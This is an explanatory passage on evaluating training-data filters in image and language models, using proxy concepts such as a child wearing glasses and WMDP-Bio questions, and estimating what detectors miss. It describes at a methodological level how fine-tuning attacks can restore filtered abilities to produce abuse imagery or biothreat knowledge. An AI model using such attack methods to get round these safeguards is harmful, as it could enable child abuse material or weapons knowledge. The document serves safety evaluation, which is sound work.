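Creţu and colleagues avoided illegal images by using a proxy concept, but their experiments still involved real children's photographs and produced new pictures of children. An ethics board approved the study. The team paid its raters and generated only as many images as the study needed for statistical power. This limit is a compromise, since each extra image makes the estimates more precise but also adds a synthetic picture of a child that someone has to view.

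The team was stricter with pictures that could be traced to a particular child. In the personalisation experiments, only internal raters judged the images of identifiable children. The researchers then deleted the personalised models. If they had deleted only the pictures, anyone who obtained a copy of a model could have used it to make more pictures of the same child in new settings.

They also published their source code but chose not to release their labelled dataset. Other teams can therefore repeat the method, but they have to label their own images and can't check the original labels one by one. Withholding the dataset seems sensible, because a public list of which web images show children would save an attacker much of the work of assembling a fine-tuning set. Reviewers who need to check the labels could do so under supervision.

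The authors later had doubts about using children's publicly available photographs without consent. An ethics board's approval doesn't resolve that concern. A parent who puts a holiday picture online has not agreed to its use in an experiment about abuse, and the child has usually had no say. Asking every family would be impossible with datasets collected from the web, so researchers who take the objection seriously would have to use licensed photographs or test a filter for something other than children. Licensed collections are smaller, and testing a filter for another subject would give weaker evidence about filtering out children. Creţu, interviewed by Koltermann, called for better proxies that reflect what attackers want while letting researchers test models ethically and legally.

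### Information hazards in biology

Researchers who filter dangerous biology out of training data face a different restriction. Much of the text that worries them comes from published science, which people can generally read and store lawfully, and an evaluator who asks a model about a pathogen doesn't commit an offence just by receiving the answer. The danger comes from what a reader might do with the information. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term "information hazard" in 2011 for the risk that spreading true information will cause harm or enable someone to cause it.

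This moves the difficulty from running the test to publishing it. An abuse image is harmful and illegal whoever holds it, but a paper can describe it as "a win" without reproducing any of the harm. In biology, the details that would convince a sceptical reader may themselves be dangerous. If a paper printed the questions, the model's correct answers and the fine-tuning data that restored the ability, readers could check the result, but some could also use the information to cause harm.

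One response is to test knowledge that is close to the dangerous kind. WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions on biological, chemical and cyber threats released in 2024, covers related and preparatory knowledge and excludes questions judged too sensitive to publish. Anyone can therefore run the same test, but a model that fails it might still answer the withheld questions correctly.

Evaluators can also share the full details only with approved readers, but this is hard to arrange. In 2011 two laboratories modified H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets. A US advisory board recommended publishing the findings without the methods. But experts at a World Health Organization meeting in early 2012 favoured full publication, partly because nobody had a workable system for giving the details only to people who needed them. The board reviewed revised manuscripts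 that March and reversed its advice, and journals published both papers in full. Evaluators who intend to withhold details should arrange beforehand who may see them.

Biology also makes it harder to tell whether an attack succeeded. To find out whether a model's design for a virus works, somebody would have to build the virus, which would usually be far more dangerous than the model's output. Evaluators therefore rely on expert judgement, known answers or computer predictions, and they can overestimate or underestimate what an attacker would achieve.

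### Whether testers should work with the real content

The best argument for authorised testing of image models is that results from a proxy may not carry over to the real content. Okawa and colleagues found that models manage some combinations of concepts and not others, so a model that readily draws a child wearing glasses may still fail to combine a child with sexual content. A filter may also block the proxy but leave the model another way to produce the unwanted concept. Only a test on the real content can show whether a particular model produces it. Offenders already run such tests without authorisation, and Free Press Journal reports that the IWF assessed 6,310 AI-generated images as illegal in the first half of 2026, more than in the whole of 2025. The IWF's analysts view such material as part of their job, so at least one organisation already has some of the experience that authorised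 testing would require.

The main argument against such testing is that a successful attack creates another abuse image. The picture may resemble a real child, and people have to look at it or rely on a program to check it. If it leaked, it could do the same harm as one made by an offender. Koltermann points out that realistic synthetic images can also waste investigators' time by sending them to look for a child who doesn't exist. If the images are kept secret, outsiders can't inspect them or repeat the test. They would have to trust the tester's report, and under the British plan the tester might be the company that built the model.

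These objections are more serious for some kinds of attack than for others. For direct misuse, a tester can stop at the first success, so each attack produces at most one illegal image, and perhaps none if the filter works. This would give only a rough idea of the success rate, but that may be enough for a developer deciding whether to release a model. Testers could also start with proxies and test for the real content only if the model passed, since a model that fails a good proxy test already needs more work.

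The case for allowing tests of model adaptation is much weaker. A realistic test could require testers to collect images of real victims, train a model on them and then secure a model that can produce more. The test would probably teach them little, because the child-filtering study has already shown with harmless pictures that fine-tuning can restore what a filter removed. Regulators could reasonably authorise the first kind of test before a release but refuse adaptation tests unless a developer claimed that its open-weight model withstood fine-tuning and had strong evidence from proxies.

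## Choosing a proxy concept

Testers who use a proxy measure how the filter affects a harmless concept and infer from that how it affects the unwanted one. How reliable this inference is depends largely on the proxy, which testers have to choose before they attack any model.

### What the proxy and the target should have in common

A useful proxy meets five conditions.

1. It contains the filtered concept. If the developer removed images of children, the proxy has to show a child, because otherwise the filter has no reason to affect the result.
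2. It has the same compositional structure as the target. CSAM combines a component that the filter removes (a child) with one that it leaves in the data (sexual conduct). The proxy should also combine a child with something that stays in the data.
3. It is lawful to produce, keep and show to raters, and it harms nobody.
4. People can label it reliably. If raters can't agree on whether a picture shows the proxy, the success rate means little.
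5. The unfiltered model can produce it. If neither of the matched models can, the testers learn nothing about the filter.

These conditions conflict. A proxy that resembles the target more closely is usually less harmless, and a more complex one may be too hard to learn for the small models that researchers can afford to train. Testers therefore have to accept a proxy that only partly meets some of the conditions, and say which ones.

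### A child wearing glasses

Creţu and colleagues replaced "sexually explicit conduct" with "wearing glasses", defined broadly enough to include goggles and monocles. They wanted a component that changes how the child looks. They reasoned that glasses, like nudity, can affect how recognisable a person is and whether a viewer takes them for a child, but without raising ethical concerns.

The proxy, children in glasses, is lawful and contains the filtered concept, children. It also roughly matches the structure of the real case, because the filter removes children but leaves adults in glasses, just as it would leave any adult pornography in the dataset. Following the same logic, the team fine-tuned the filtered models on ordinary pictures of children, not children in glasses, because an attacker whose model can already generate nudity only has to supply the missing component.

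However, the proxy may be easier to produce than the target, because many ordinary photographs show children wearing glasses. An unfiltered model can learn the whole combination from these examples, and even the filtered model probably saw a few that the detector missed. CSAM should be far rarer in a dataset whose developer has removed known abuse images, so a model would mostly have to compose it. Testers could correct for this difference by removing every picture of a child in glasses from both models' training data, while keeping other pictures of children in the unfiltered model's data. Both models would then have to compose the proxy.

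The proxy also represents a developer who filters out images of children but not sexual images. If the developer removed both, the training data would lack both components of CSAM. A test with glasses would understate the protection in that case, because the test model would still have trained on all the images of glasses.

Raters can usually see whether somebody is wearing glasses, but they have to guess whether that person is under 18. They rarely disagree about real images. Creţu and colleagues tested their detectors on 12,000 hand-labelled images from the web, and had to set aside only 78 because the annotators disagreed. Pictures from the filtered models are more ambiguous. With handwritten prompts, raters put the average age of the children at about 15, so many of the pictures show someone close to 18, where raters are most likely to disagree.

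The unfiltered models could produce recognisable children, even though the team trained them on at most 34 million images at a resolution of only 256 by 256 pixels. They might not have been able to produce a more complex proxy concept. Creţu and colleagues acknowledge that such proxies might require larger training datasets for the unfiltered model to be able to produce them.

They also admit that CSAM is more complex than a child wearing glasses, and that a model's ability may differ between the two. Their test covers only images with faces, many of which don't show a body, and any bodies shown are clothed. They did not test particular poses or images without faces, which may matter to offenders. One of their two datasets, LAION-Face, would have been a poor basis for a faceless proxy because it includes only images in which software had detected a face. They can't check their hypothesis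 that glasses represent the compositional nature of CSAM, because that would mean generating CSAM.

It is therefore hard to say whether the study makes child filtering look better or worse than it is. The proxy probably makes it look worse, because a child in glasses is easier to generate than the target. The small scale of the models makes it look better. Creţu and colleagues expect attacks to be easier on models trained on larger datasets, where a filter of the same quality leaves more images of children in the data and the model is better at combining concepts.

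### Proxies for dangerous knowledge

For language models, the question is instead what the model knows. O'Brien and colleagues tested their filter with WMDP-Bio, the biology questions in WMDP. These cover areas such as virology, bioterrorism and the viruses researchers use to carry genes into cells. They are a proxy for the background knowledge someone planning an attack might want from a model.

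A proxy differs most from the harmful capability it stands for when it tests only knowledge and not practical ability. O'Brien and colleagues point out that WMDP-Bio doesn't measure dangerous capabilities directly, and that these may also depend on skills such as interpreting images and using software tools. A model could answer most of the questions correctly and still be little help to someone in a laboratory.

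To make sure the proxy was within the unfiltered model's ability, the researchers trained the model until it answered 50% of the questions correctly, then spent the rest of their computing budget on filtering experiments. Since guessing gives 25%, the model was only a third of the way from chance to a perfect score. This leaves a fairly narrow range, between 25% and 50%, in which to detect a filter's effect, even before allowing for the faults of multiple-choice tests.

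This design is also partly circular. The WMDP project assembled 24,453 documents on the same subjects as its questions. O'Brien and colleagues drew the filter's list of key terms from those documents, and later fine-tuned the filtered models on them in their attacks. A filter built this way may be better at removing what the WMDP questions cover than at removing the more dangerous material that the question writers left out. Testers can reduce this risk by having someone who hasn't seen the filter write a separate set of questions.

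The fine-tuning attack may have been easier than a real one. The WMDP team spent over $200,000 on its datasets and evaluations, and O'Brien and colleagues suspect that assembling truly hazardous training data would take even more expertise. If so, a filter could hold up better against real attackers than against testers who already have a dataset. But O'Brien and colleagues add that nobody understands well how the effort of assembling such data relates to the effect of training on it.

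Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, chose medicine as their proxy and tried to keep the model's knowledge of biology intact. They explain that they couldn't afford to train models large enough to show measurable dangerous capabilities. Even medical knowledge was hard to test at their scale. In early experiments, models with 1.8 billion weights did poorly on the relevant tests after training on ordinary web text, so the researchers switched to educational web pages. Their smaller models were still too weak for exam questions, so they measured how well those models predicted the text of medical articles.

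Glarou and Jaggi (2026) used the same proxy in *DETER* for models with up to about a billion weights. They wanted a subject that depends heavily on knowledge, that small models can learn measurably, and that is closely related to another subject the model should still know. Because small models often score near chance on exam questions, Glarou and Jaggi measured the probability the model gave to the correct answer instead of counting correct answers. This kind of measure can make a proxy usable with a model that would otherwise be too weak to test.

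Medicine is a proxy for any specialised knowledge that overlaps with a subject people want the model to keep. Researchers can also draw on much existing material, such as the Indian medical entrance exams, US licensing exams and health questions typed into search engines by ordinary people that Rathi and Radford used.

Medical knowledge differs most from dangerous biological knowledge in how much of it there is and how widely it is spread. Medicine comes up everywhere, and Glarou and Jaggi removed documents that made up 20% of their training text. Dangerous biological knowledge is presumably much rarer. Because of this difference, a test on medicine could make filtering look either less or more effective than it would be on dangerous biology. Medicine is hard to filter because stray facts remain in all sorts of documents, so a good method could look poor. But a model needs thousands of facts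 to pass a medical exam, while an attacker may lack only a few, and a handful of missed documents could supply them. Glarou and Jaggi say their results do not establish that the trends they saw extend to hazardous capabilities, other subjects or larger models.

Both proxies also cover only knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues discuss two studies in which models trained on data filtered for toxic and other harmful text were sometimes easier to attack with certain prompts than unfiltered models. They suspect that filtering works for precise facts found in a small part of the data, but not for general tendencies such as using toxic language or attempting to comply with harmful requests. A good result on medicine or WMDP-Bio would therefore be poor evidence that filtering can stop a model from writing abuse.

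### How a proxy can mislead

If the proxy is easier than the target, a sound filter can look weak. If it is harder, a weak filter can look sound. A simple model shows why. Suppose that a model asked for a picture containing a child draws a recognisable child with probability $a$, and then gets the rest of the picture right with probability $k$. Its success rate on the whole picture is

$$r = a \times k.$$

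Filtering out children lowers $a$, but $k$ depends on what else the picture has to contain. $k$ may be close to 1 for glasses and close to 0 for a complicated scene. With a complicated proxy, the filtered model will fail most of the time even if the filter did almost nothing, and a careless tester will attribute those failures to the filter. With a very simple proxy, the model will succeed after a few queries, even though the target might have taken hundreds.

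Comparing matched models removes part of this problem. If the filter changes $a$ from $a_0$ to $a_1$ and leaves $k$ alone, the filtered model's success rate divided by the unfiltered model's is

$$\frac{a_1 \times k}{a_0 \times k} = \frac{a_1}{a_0},$$

which no longer depends on $k$. The relative drop in success should therefore carry over from proxy to target better than the number of queries does. A developer who wants to state how many queries CSAM would take can't get that figure from a test with glasses, however carefully the testers ran it.

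Even the relative drop carries over only if the filter affects $a$ equally in every kind of picture, which is doubtful. The children drawn by the filtered models looked much older, so the filter probably reduced the chance of getting a young child more than the chance of getting a teenager. A filter may also affect some views, styles or settings more than others, depending on which pictures it missed.

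If an attacker gets a filtered model to produce the proxy, a picture of a child wearing glasses, then the filter failed to keep the model from learning what a child looks like. This doesn't prove that the model can produce CSAM, because something else may still prevent it, such as a lack of sexual images in the data, a failure to combine the two components, or a separate safeguard. But the developer can no longer claim that the model is unable to produce CSAM because it never learned about children.

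An attacker's failure to obtain the proxy has more possible explanations than a success, so it usually supports a less firm conclusion. The model may be unable to depict children, or it may be able to depict them but not add glasses. The testers may also have written poor prompts or used raters who were too strict. Tests on the unfiltered model and on adults in glasses can rule out some of these explanations. Even then, the testers have shown only that one combination is hard to get, and the model might still produce another.

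The difficulty of the proxy also matters. A model that can't draw even a plain picture of a child is unlikely to manage anything more complicated that includes one, so failure on an easy proxy is evidence that the filter works. GLIDE's developers, for example, couldn't get it to draw a person at all. Failure only on an elaborate scene is weak evidence. When an attacker succeeds in producing the proxy, the result is more worrying if the proxy is hard. Developers who want to claim that their filter works should therefore test it on easy proxies, and critics who want to show that the model could produce the target should look for hard ones.

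WMDP-Bio's questions are probably easier than the ones its writers withheld, so a filtered model that answers them correctly is not necessarily dangerous. A model that gets them wrong probably lacks the more advanced knowledge too, unless the developer built the filter around those particular questions.

### Checking a conclusion with several proxies

An experiment by Creţu and colleagues shows how much the choice of proxy can matter. To imitate a perfect filter, they used Stable Diffusion 1.4 and Sprigatito, a Pokémon character that came out after the model was trained. They fine-tuned the model on pictures of the character, and in one version they scrambled its name because "gatito", Spanish for a small cat, might have helped the model. When they fine-tuned only the drawing network under the scrambled name, the model could place the character in a forest but couldn't reliably put glasses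 on it. When they also fine-tuned the text encoder, 85 out of 100 pictures showed the character wearing glasses.

A tester who had stopped after the drawing network would have concluded that the missing concept was hard to combine with others if they had looked only at glasses, and easy if they had looked only at forests.

Results for a single proxy can also depend on how testers measure it. Glarou and Jaggi's method filters out medical documents and also trains the model to be worse at predicting some of them. At their largest model size, attackers needed about nine times as much fine-tuning to undo this method as to undo a filter that removes individual medical words, measured by how well the models predicted medical articles. On medical questions, the two models' scores had converged by the end of the attack.

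Testers can deal with this by using several harmless proxies that differ in known ways. Suppose a developer filters dogs from an image model's training data, and the unwanted content is a picture of a dog in a full-body dinosaur costume, which the testers pretend is illegal to produce. They choose four proxies. The first, a dog on a lawn, adds very little to the filtered concept. The second, a dog wearing sunglasses, adds one simple object. The third shows a dog from behind, so its face is hidden. The fourth, a dog riding a bicycle under water, is both rare and complex. The table gives invented success rates and the number of queries needed for a 95% chance of success.

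| Proxy | Success rate, unfiltered model | Success rate, filtered model | Queries, unfiltered model | Queries, filtered model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog on a lawn | 90% | 30% | 2 | 9 |
| Dog wearing sunglasses | 75% | 25% | 3 | 11 |
| Dog seen from behind | 60% | 3% | 4 | 99 |
| Dog riding a bicycle under water | 6% | 2% | 49 | 149 |

The filter cuts the success rate to a third for the bicycle, the lawn and the dog in sunglasses. Agreement among three such different proxies is better evidence about the filter than a result from any one of them. Testers who had tried only the bicycle might call the filter strong because an attacker needs 149 queries. But an attacker needs 49 even without the filter, so most of the difficulty comes from the bicycle and the water. If testers had tried only the lawn, which takes nine queries with the filter, they might call the filter useless.

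The exception is the view from behind, where the success rate falls to a twentieth. This could happen if the detector missed mainly close-ups of dogs' faces, so that the filtered model learned faces but very little about the rest of the animal. The testers could check by looking at a sample of the dog pictures left in the data. Until they have an explanation, they should report that the filter's effect depends on the view, and not average the four results into one figure.

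Since a dog in a dinosaur costume is harmless, the testers can write down their prediction and then test the target itself, which they couldn't do with CSAM. If the costume picture also becomes a third as likely, the three proxies that agreed were accurate. If it becomes a twentieth as likely, the view from behind was the better proxy, perhaps because the costume covers the dog's face. Repeating the test with other subjects and other pretend targets would show how often proxies predict the target's relative drop, and which kinds predict it best. It wouldn't prove that the same proxies work for CSAM, but it would replace some of the guesswork about glasses with evidence.

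For a filter on children, a similar set might include a child alone, a child holding an umbrella, a child in a winter coat seen from behind, and a child conducting an orchestra. The view from behind would cover images without faces, which the glasses test leaves out, and the orchestra image would test poses and complex scenes. None of these images is closer to abuse than the original proxy.

Adding proxies takes little work compared with training. Creţu and colleagues spent five days on four GPUs training each of their main models, but testers can try any number of proxies on the same pair of models with only new prompts and more of the raters' time. The main drawback is ethical, since each additional proxy for a child filter means generating more synthetic pictures of children. Testers should also choose the whole set of proxies before they see any results, and report the result for every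 proxy. Otherwise a developer who tested a dozen could publish only the most favorable result.

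## Measuring what the filter leaves in the data

Proxies help testers find out what a filtered model can do, but to explain the result, testers also need to know how many examples of the filtered concept the detector missed. When a filtered model still draws children, a better detector might solve the problem if the model learned from half a million overlooked photographs, but probably not if it learned from only a few dozen.

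### Recall, false positives and precision

Testers need three figures for a filter that removes images of children. Recall is the share of images with a child that the detector flags. The false positive rate is the share of images without a child that it flags. Precision is the share of flagged images that contain a child.

Creţu and colleagues tested the detector they later used as their filter on 9,937 hand-labelled images from CC3M, a collection of captioned web images published by Google. A child appeared in 1,675 of them. The detector flagged about 1,573 of these and about 2,892 of the 8,262 images without a child, which gives

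$$\text{recall} = \frac{1573}{1675} = 93.9\%, \quad \text{false positive rate} = \frac{2892}{8262} = 35.0\%, \quad \text{precision} = \frac{1573}{1573 + 2892} = 35.2\%.$$

A detector that flagged every image would have perfect recall, so a recall figure means little without the false positive rate. In *A Manually Annotated Image-Caption Dataset for Detecting Children in the Wild*, Kireev, Meier and colleagues (2025) tested Amazon Rekognition, a commercial service that estimates age from faces. They flagged an image if the estimated age fell below a cut-off. Raising the cut-off increased recall from 64.1% to 74.9%, but made false positives five and a half times as common.

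Precision also depends on how common children are in the dataset. They appear in 17% of the labelled images but only about 7% of all images in CC3M. The filter removed 27.2% of CC3M, so about a quarter of the images it removed showed a child. Removing the rest discarded useful training data, which can make the model worse at other subjects.

### Testing on the real training data

A detector's recall on one collection of images doesn't reliably predict its recall on another. Kireev and colleagues found that Amazon's service caught 61% of the children in the CC3M sample when they used the midpoint of its age estimate. Using the same rule, Creţu and colleagues found that it caught 86% in LAION-Face, where every image contains a face that software could detect. Their own filter did worse on LAION-Face, catching 87.3% of the children compared with 93.9% in CC3M. A developer who assumed that the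 filter's recall on CC3M would hold for LAION-Face would have underestimated the number of missed images by about half.

Testers therefore need a random sample of the data they will train on, labelled by people. When Kireev and colleagues produced the CC3M labels, two of them judged the apparent age of the people in each image and labelled the image "child" if they thought it more likely than not that somebody in it was under 18. They then discussed their disagreements. The paper reports a kappa of about 0.98, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. That value is consistent with the 63 disagreements that remained after discussion, so two people working separately would probably agree less often.

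Leaving out difficult images makes a detector look better than it is. According to Kireev and colleagues, earlier public datasets for this task contained only images with faces, and most contained only photographs. Amazon's service found no face in 15.5% of the CC3M images with children. If the benchmark had excluded those images, the service's recall would have risen from 64% to 76%. Creţu and colleagues suspect that a similar problem inflated the 99.0% recall that Caetano and colleagues reported for another detector in 2025. Caetano and colleagues did not count drawings as depictions of children, and tested recall only on images whose captions contained certain words related to children or families.

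The CC3M sample also leaves out any children that the software used to find people missed. Children are rare enough in the dataset that labelling a purely random sample would have taken too long, so Kireev and colleagues ran this software first and sampled only from the 42% of images in which it found someone. Any children it missed may well be the ones that other detectors would also miss.

Testers could check this by labelling some of the discarded images. If they found no child in 1,000 of them, they could be 95% confident that fewer than 0.3% contained one. With 1.3 million discarded images, that would still allow for almost 4,000 images of children.

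### How well current detectors find children

Creţu and colleagues compared more than 20 detectors on the CC3M sample and on 2,000 images from LAION-Face that they labelled in the same way. Some image detectors estimated age from faces or bodies. Others used a model that answers questions about pictures to check whether the image contained a child. Caption detectors either searched for particular words or used a language model. The researchers also combined image and caption detectors, flagging an image if either one flagged it.

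The table shows the detector with the highest recall for each kind of input, and the one they used to filter LAION-Face.

| Dataset and input | Recall | False positive rate | Precision | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC3M, caption | 58.8% | 5.9% | 66.7% | 7.3 |
| CC3M, image | 87.9% | 10.9% | 62.0% | 0.16 |
| CC3M, image and caption (used as filter) | 93.9% | 35.0% | 35.2% | 0.17 |
| LAION-Face, caption | 67.5% | 7.0% | 56.5% | 7.0 |
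| LAION-Face, image | 86.1% | 7.1% | 62.2% | 0.52 |
| LAION-Face, image and caption | 92.4% | 13.3% | 48.5% | 7.5 |
| LAION-Face, image and caption (used as filter) | 87.3% | 18.1% | 39.6% | 0.14 |

Using captions as well as images helps because a caption can mention a child whose face is hidden, and an image detector can find a child the caption doesn't mention. But detectors often fail on the same images. In tests by Kireev and colleagues, a caption detector found 45.9% of the children and Amazon's service found 64.1%. Together they found 75.3%, compared with about 81% if their errors had been unrelated, because some children had hidden faces and captions that didn't indicate a child was present.

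Gaining the last few points of recall can mean more false positives or a slower filter. On CC3M, the question-answering model found 89.8% of the children when it could also read the caption, with a false positive rate of 13.0%. Adding a broad word search raised recall to 93.9%. In the labelled sample, this caught about 70 more images of children but also flagged about 1,800 more images without any, partly because the search matched letters inside longer words, just as a search for "cat" would flag a caption containing the word "education". A variant built on a different language model reached 94.0% but took twice as long.

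The detector with the highest recall on LAION-Face relied on two commercial services. Creţu and colleagues estimated that labeling the whole dataset with it would cost $23,400 and take 11,920 days, although 7.5 seconds for each of 34 million images comes to about 2,980 days, or eight years. Running many requests at once would shorten this, but providers may limit the rate.

The team chose a detector that it could run on its own hardware, which saved money but raised the share of children it missed from 7.6% to 12.7%. Labelling LAION-Face still took nine days on eight GPUs, more than three times the GPU time used to train a model on the same dataset.

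At that speed, labeling a dataset of two billion images would take about 100,000 GPU-hours, probably at least as much computing as training the original Stable Diffusion models took. A large company could afford this, but it would be a serious expense for a small developer of open-weight models.

### How many images of children remain

To estimate the number of images left behind, testers multiply the size of the dataset $N$ by the share of images that show a child, $s$, and by the share of those that the detector misses, $1 - r$, where $r$ is recall:

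$$\text{images left} = N \times s \times (1 - r).$$

For CC3M, the team could download 2,267,817 images. About 41.9% contained people, and 16.9% of those contained a child. The detector missed 6.1% of the children, so the estimate is

$$2{,}267{,}817 \times 0.419 \times 0.169 \times 0.061 \approx 9{,}800.$$

Creţu and colleagues give this as a minimum, since it leaves out any children in images where the software detected no people.

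About 11.9% of LAION-Face's 34,325,695 images show a child, and the filter missed 12.7% of those, which leaves about 519,000 images of children in the data. This estimate is imprecise because the labelled sample contained only 237 images of children, of which the detector missed 30. Each of those 30 represents about 17,300 images in the full dataset, so a few more or fewer misses would change the estimate considerably. The 95% range for the share missed is about 8.4% to 16.9%, or roughly 340,000 to 690,000 images. The same calculation for CC3M, where the detector missed about 102 of 1,675, gives a narrower range of about 8,000 to 11,600 images.

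These ranges account only for random sampling error in measuring recall, not for mistakes in the labels or for the children that the CC3M sample left out.

Testers could get a more direct estimate by labelling a random sample of the images that remain after filtering. About 2% of the remaining LAION-Face images should show a child, so a sample of 5,000 would contain about 100 such images, enough to estimate the total to within about 20%. This method also avoids the gap in the CC3M benchmark, because it doesn't rely on software to find the people first.

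If 7% of two billion images showed a child, a filter with 93.9% recall would miss about 8.5 million.

### Filtering text in two stages

O'Brien and colleagues limited the compute needed for filtering by running the more compute-intensive detector on only a small part of the data. The first stage searched each document for terms from a blocklist and kept documents with fewer than two. This cleared 91.58% of the documents in the main training set. In the full two-stage version, a small language model then read the remaining documents and decided which to remove. The researchers had trained this model on 198,184 examples, including dangerous biology, ordinary biology and general text.

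They used two versions of the filter:

- The strong filter skipped the second stage and removed every document with two or more blocked terms. That was 8.42% of the main training set and 9.36% of the annealing set, a smaller collection of higher-quality and specialised text for the final phase of training.
- The weak filter treated the main training set in the same way but used both stages on the annealing set, where it removed 4.96% of documents.

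O'Brien and colleagues preferred to remove too much data rather than too little. They estimate that running the second-stage classifier took 0.83% of the compute used to train the model. The whole filtering run took about a day and a half on 80 GPUs.

These percentages measure how much text the filter removed, not how much biothreat-related text it missed. On the annealing set, the weak filter removed a document only if both stages flagged it, so its recall there can't be higher than that of either stage. If the blocklist caught 95% of the unwanted documents and the classifier caught 90% of those, together they would catch 85.5%. The child filter instead removed an image if either detector flagged it, which raised recall but also produced more false positives.

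A developer of an image model could copy the two-stage design, but software that detects people would be a better first stage than a caption search, because too many captions fail to mention the children in the picture. More than half of CC3M would then skip the resource-intensive second stage, but any child the software overlooked would stay in the data.

### Whether the remainder is enough to learn from

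A filter with high recall can still fail if the images it misses are enough to teach the model the concept. In *How Many Van Goghs Does It Take to Van Gogh?*, Verma, Rassin and colleagues (2024) estimated how many training images Stable Diffusion needs before it can imitate a particular person or art style. Ideally, they would have trained a series of models on different numbers of images, but they estimated that this would cost about $10 million for a single concept with 100,000 images available.

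They used existing models instead, and compared people and art styles that appear in the training data at very different frequencies. They assembled two sets of 400 people and two of 400 art styles, and estimated how many training images showed each person or style. They then generated 1,000 pictures of each and used software to score how closely the pictures resembled the training images. Finally, they ordered each set from rarest to most common and looked for the point where the scores jumped.

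The imitation threshold was between 234 and 527 images for people, depending on the set and the model, and between 112 and 241 for art styles. *How Many Images Does It Take?* (Verma, 2025), the published version of the study, gives an overall range of 200 to 700.

The CC3M filter left about 19 times as many images of children as the highest threshold in the 2024 version, and the LAION-Face filter left almost 1,000 times as many. It's therefore unsurprising that the filtered models could still draw children. But the thresholds don't apply directly to children, because learning a celebrity's face means linking a name to one person's features, while "child" covers people of many ages and appearances. A model might need more examples to learn the broader concept, or fewer, because it has already learned a lot about people from pictures of adults.

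The method also assumes that every image of a concept teaches the model equally, which Verma and colleagues acknowledge is doubtful. One person appeared in 706 training images, well above the threshold for celebrities, but she was alone in only six of them, and the model drew her poorly. A count can also be too low if it misses other spellings of a name. The model could imitate an actor with only 172 images under one spelling because more than 12,000 were under another. An evaluator who counted only the first spelling would have concluded that the model needed far fewer images than it did.

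For a filter that removes images of children, the kind of image that remains may therefore matter as much as the number. A small figure in the background is harder to detect than a portrait, and probably teaches the model less about what a child looks like. The filter may be better than its recall suggests if the detector misses mostly background figures, and may be worse if it misses clear portraits. Nobody yet knows which images of children contribute to a model's ability to produce CSAM. Creţu and colleagues recommend studying this so that developers can improve detection where it matters.

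If a threshold of about 500 images did apply to children, a filter would need a recall of 99.7% to get below it on CC3M, and 99.988% on LAION-Face, which contains about 4.1 million images of children. It would also be very hard to show that a detector had reached 99.988%. The detector would have to flag about 24,500 labelled images of children without a single miss, and testers would have to look through some 200,000 random images from LAION-Face to find that many.

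### How accurate the labels need to be

Rathi and Radford are more optimistic about imperfect detectors. They found that a poor classifier could still make a good filter for removing medicine from a language model's training data if they lowered the score at which it flags text, which raises recall but also produces more false positives. This worked only with enough compute for training the model. They also found that filtering is "highly sensitive to label noise", meaning that labelling mistakes make the filter noticeably less effective.

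That remedy works only if the examples the detector misses still get fairly high scores. Amazon's service gives no age estimate when it finds no face, so its recall on CC3M can't exceed 84.5% at any threshold. At that recall, it also flags 72.1% of the images without children. Text classifiers can usually score every passage, which may partly explain why adjusting the threshold helped in the medical experiments.

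Unwanted material can also appear inside documents on other subjects. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, picked up some basic French from phrases scattered through English web pages. A detector that judges whole documents would have correctly labelled most of those pages as English and missed the French. They therefore trained a classifier to label tokens, which are words or parts of words, and removed only the medical tokens.

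The document classifier had an F1 score of 0.941 and the token classifier 0.894. F1 combines precision and recall into one number between 0 and 1. Yet filtering by token removed as much of the model's medical ability as filtering by document, and less of its knowledge of biology. A developer choosing by F1 score would therefore have picked the worse filter. The two scores aren't comparable, because labelling a whole page correctly is easier than labelling each word on it.

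Both classifiers also look for text about medicine, whereas the developer wants to remove text that teaches a model medicine. Rathi and Radford point out that some medical passages add nothing to what a model can do, and some passages that improve its medical ability contain no medical knowledge. Even a classifier with perfect recall for medical text would leave that second group in the data.

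## Training matched models with and without the filter

Once testers know roughly how many examples a filter missed, they can train a model on the filtered data and check whether it can produce the proxy. If it can't, the model may just be too weak, so they also need a matched model, trained on the unfiltered data, that can. Suppose a model trained on images filtered to remove dogs draws a recognisable dog in 2% of attempts. If the matched unfiltered model does so in 80%, the filter made a large difference. If it does so in only 3%, neither model can draw dogs reliably, and the testers have learned almost nothing about the filter.

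### Matching two image models

Creţu and colleagues trained models of the Stable Diffusion 1.x type because people who make AI-generated CSAM often use it. They could train on only a fraction of the usual amount of data, so they used CC3M and LAION-Face instead of part of LAION-2B-en, a common choice for full-size models. LAION-2B-en's images are so varied and its captions so unreliable that a model might not learn well from a small part of it. CC3M is smaller but has carefully cleaned captions. LAION-Face also has messy captions, but all of its images contain faces.

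On each dataset, the filtered and unfiltered models started from the same random weights, went through the data in the same order and used the same random noise during training. Without these precautions, some of the difference between the two models could come from chance. Because of this matching, the two models drew people with similar clothes, backgrounds and hand positions when given the same prompt and starting noise, but the person in the filtered model's picture looked older.

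Testers can't keep everything the same, because filtering shrinks the dataset. The child filter removed about 27% of the images in both CC3M and LAION-Face. If the filtered models trained for as many steps as the unfiltered ones, as the matched settings imply, they saw each remaining image about 37% more often, or roughly 26 times instead of 19 on CC3M. This includes the images of children that the detector missed. The filter removed 94% of CC3M's images of children, but the number of times the model trained on such an image fell by only about 92%. On LAION-Face, the filter removed 87% of them, but the number fell by only 83%.

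Testers could avoid the repetition by stopping the filtered model's training earlier, but with less training it might draw everything a little worse. They could also train a third model on the original dataset with a random 27% of the images removed. If this model drew children as well as the unfiltered one, the smaller amount of data couldn't explain the filtered model's failures. The main result of the child-filtering study probably doesn't need this control, since filtering had no measurable effect on how well prompts for "woman" worked. The control would be more useful for studying side effects, which may come from losing particular pictures or from having less data overall.

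### Matching two language models

O'Brien and colleagues trained each of their 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens, first 500 billion from general web text and then 50 billion from the annealing set. The filters removed some of this text, so the researchers repeated a small part of the remaining data to bring the filtered models to the same total.

With the weak filter, the researchers also replaced the documents they had removed from the annealing set. The replacements were documents that the blocklist had flagged but the classifier had labeled acceptable. This kept the share of scientific writing about the same. Otherwise the filtered model might have done badly on questions about dangerous biology simply because it had been trained on less scientific writing.

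The strong filter also removed a lot of harmless biology. If a model trained this way gets a question wrong, it may lack either the dangerous fact or the background needed to understand the question. Either gap makes the model less useful to an attacker, but a developer who wants to sell the model to biologists needs to know which one it has. O'Brien and colleagues therefore tested school and college biology separately.

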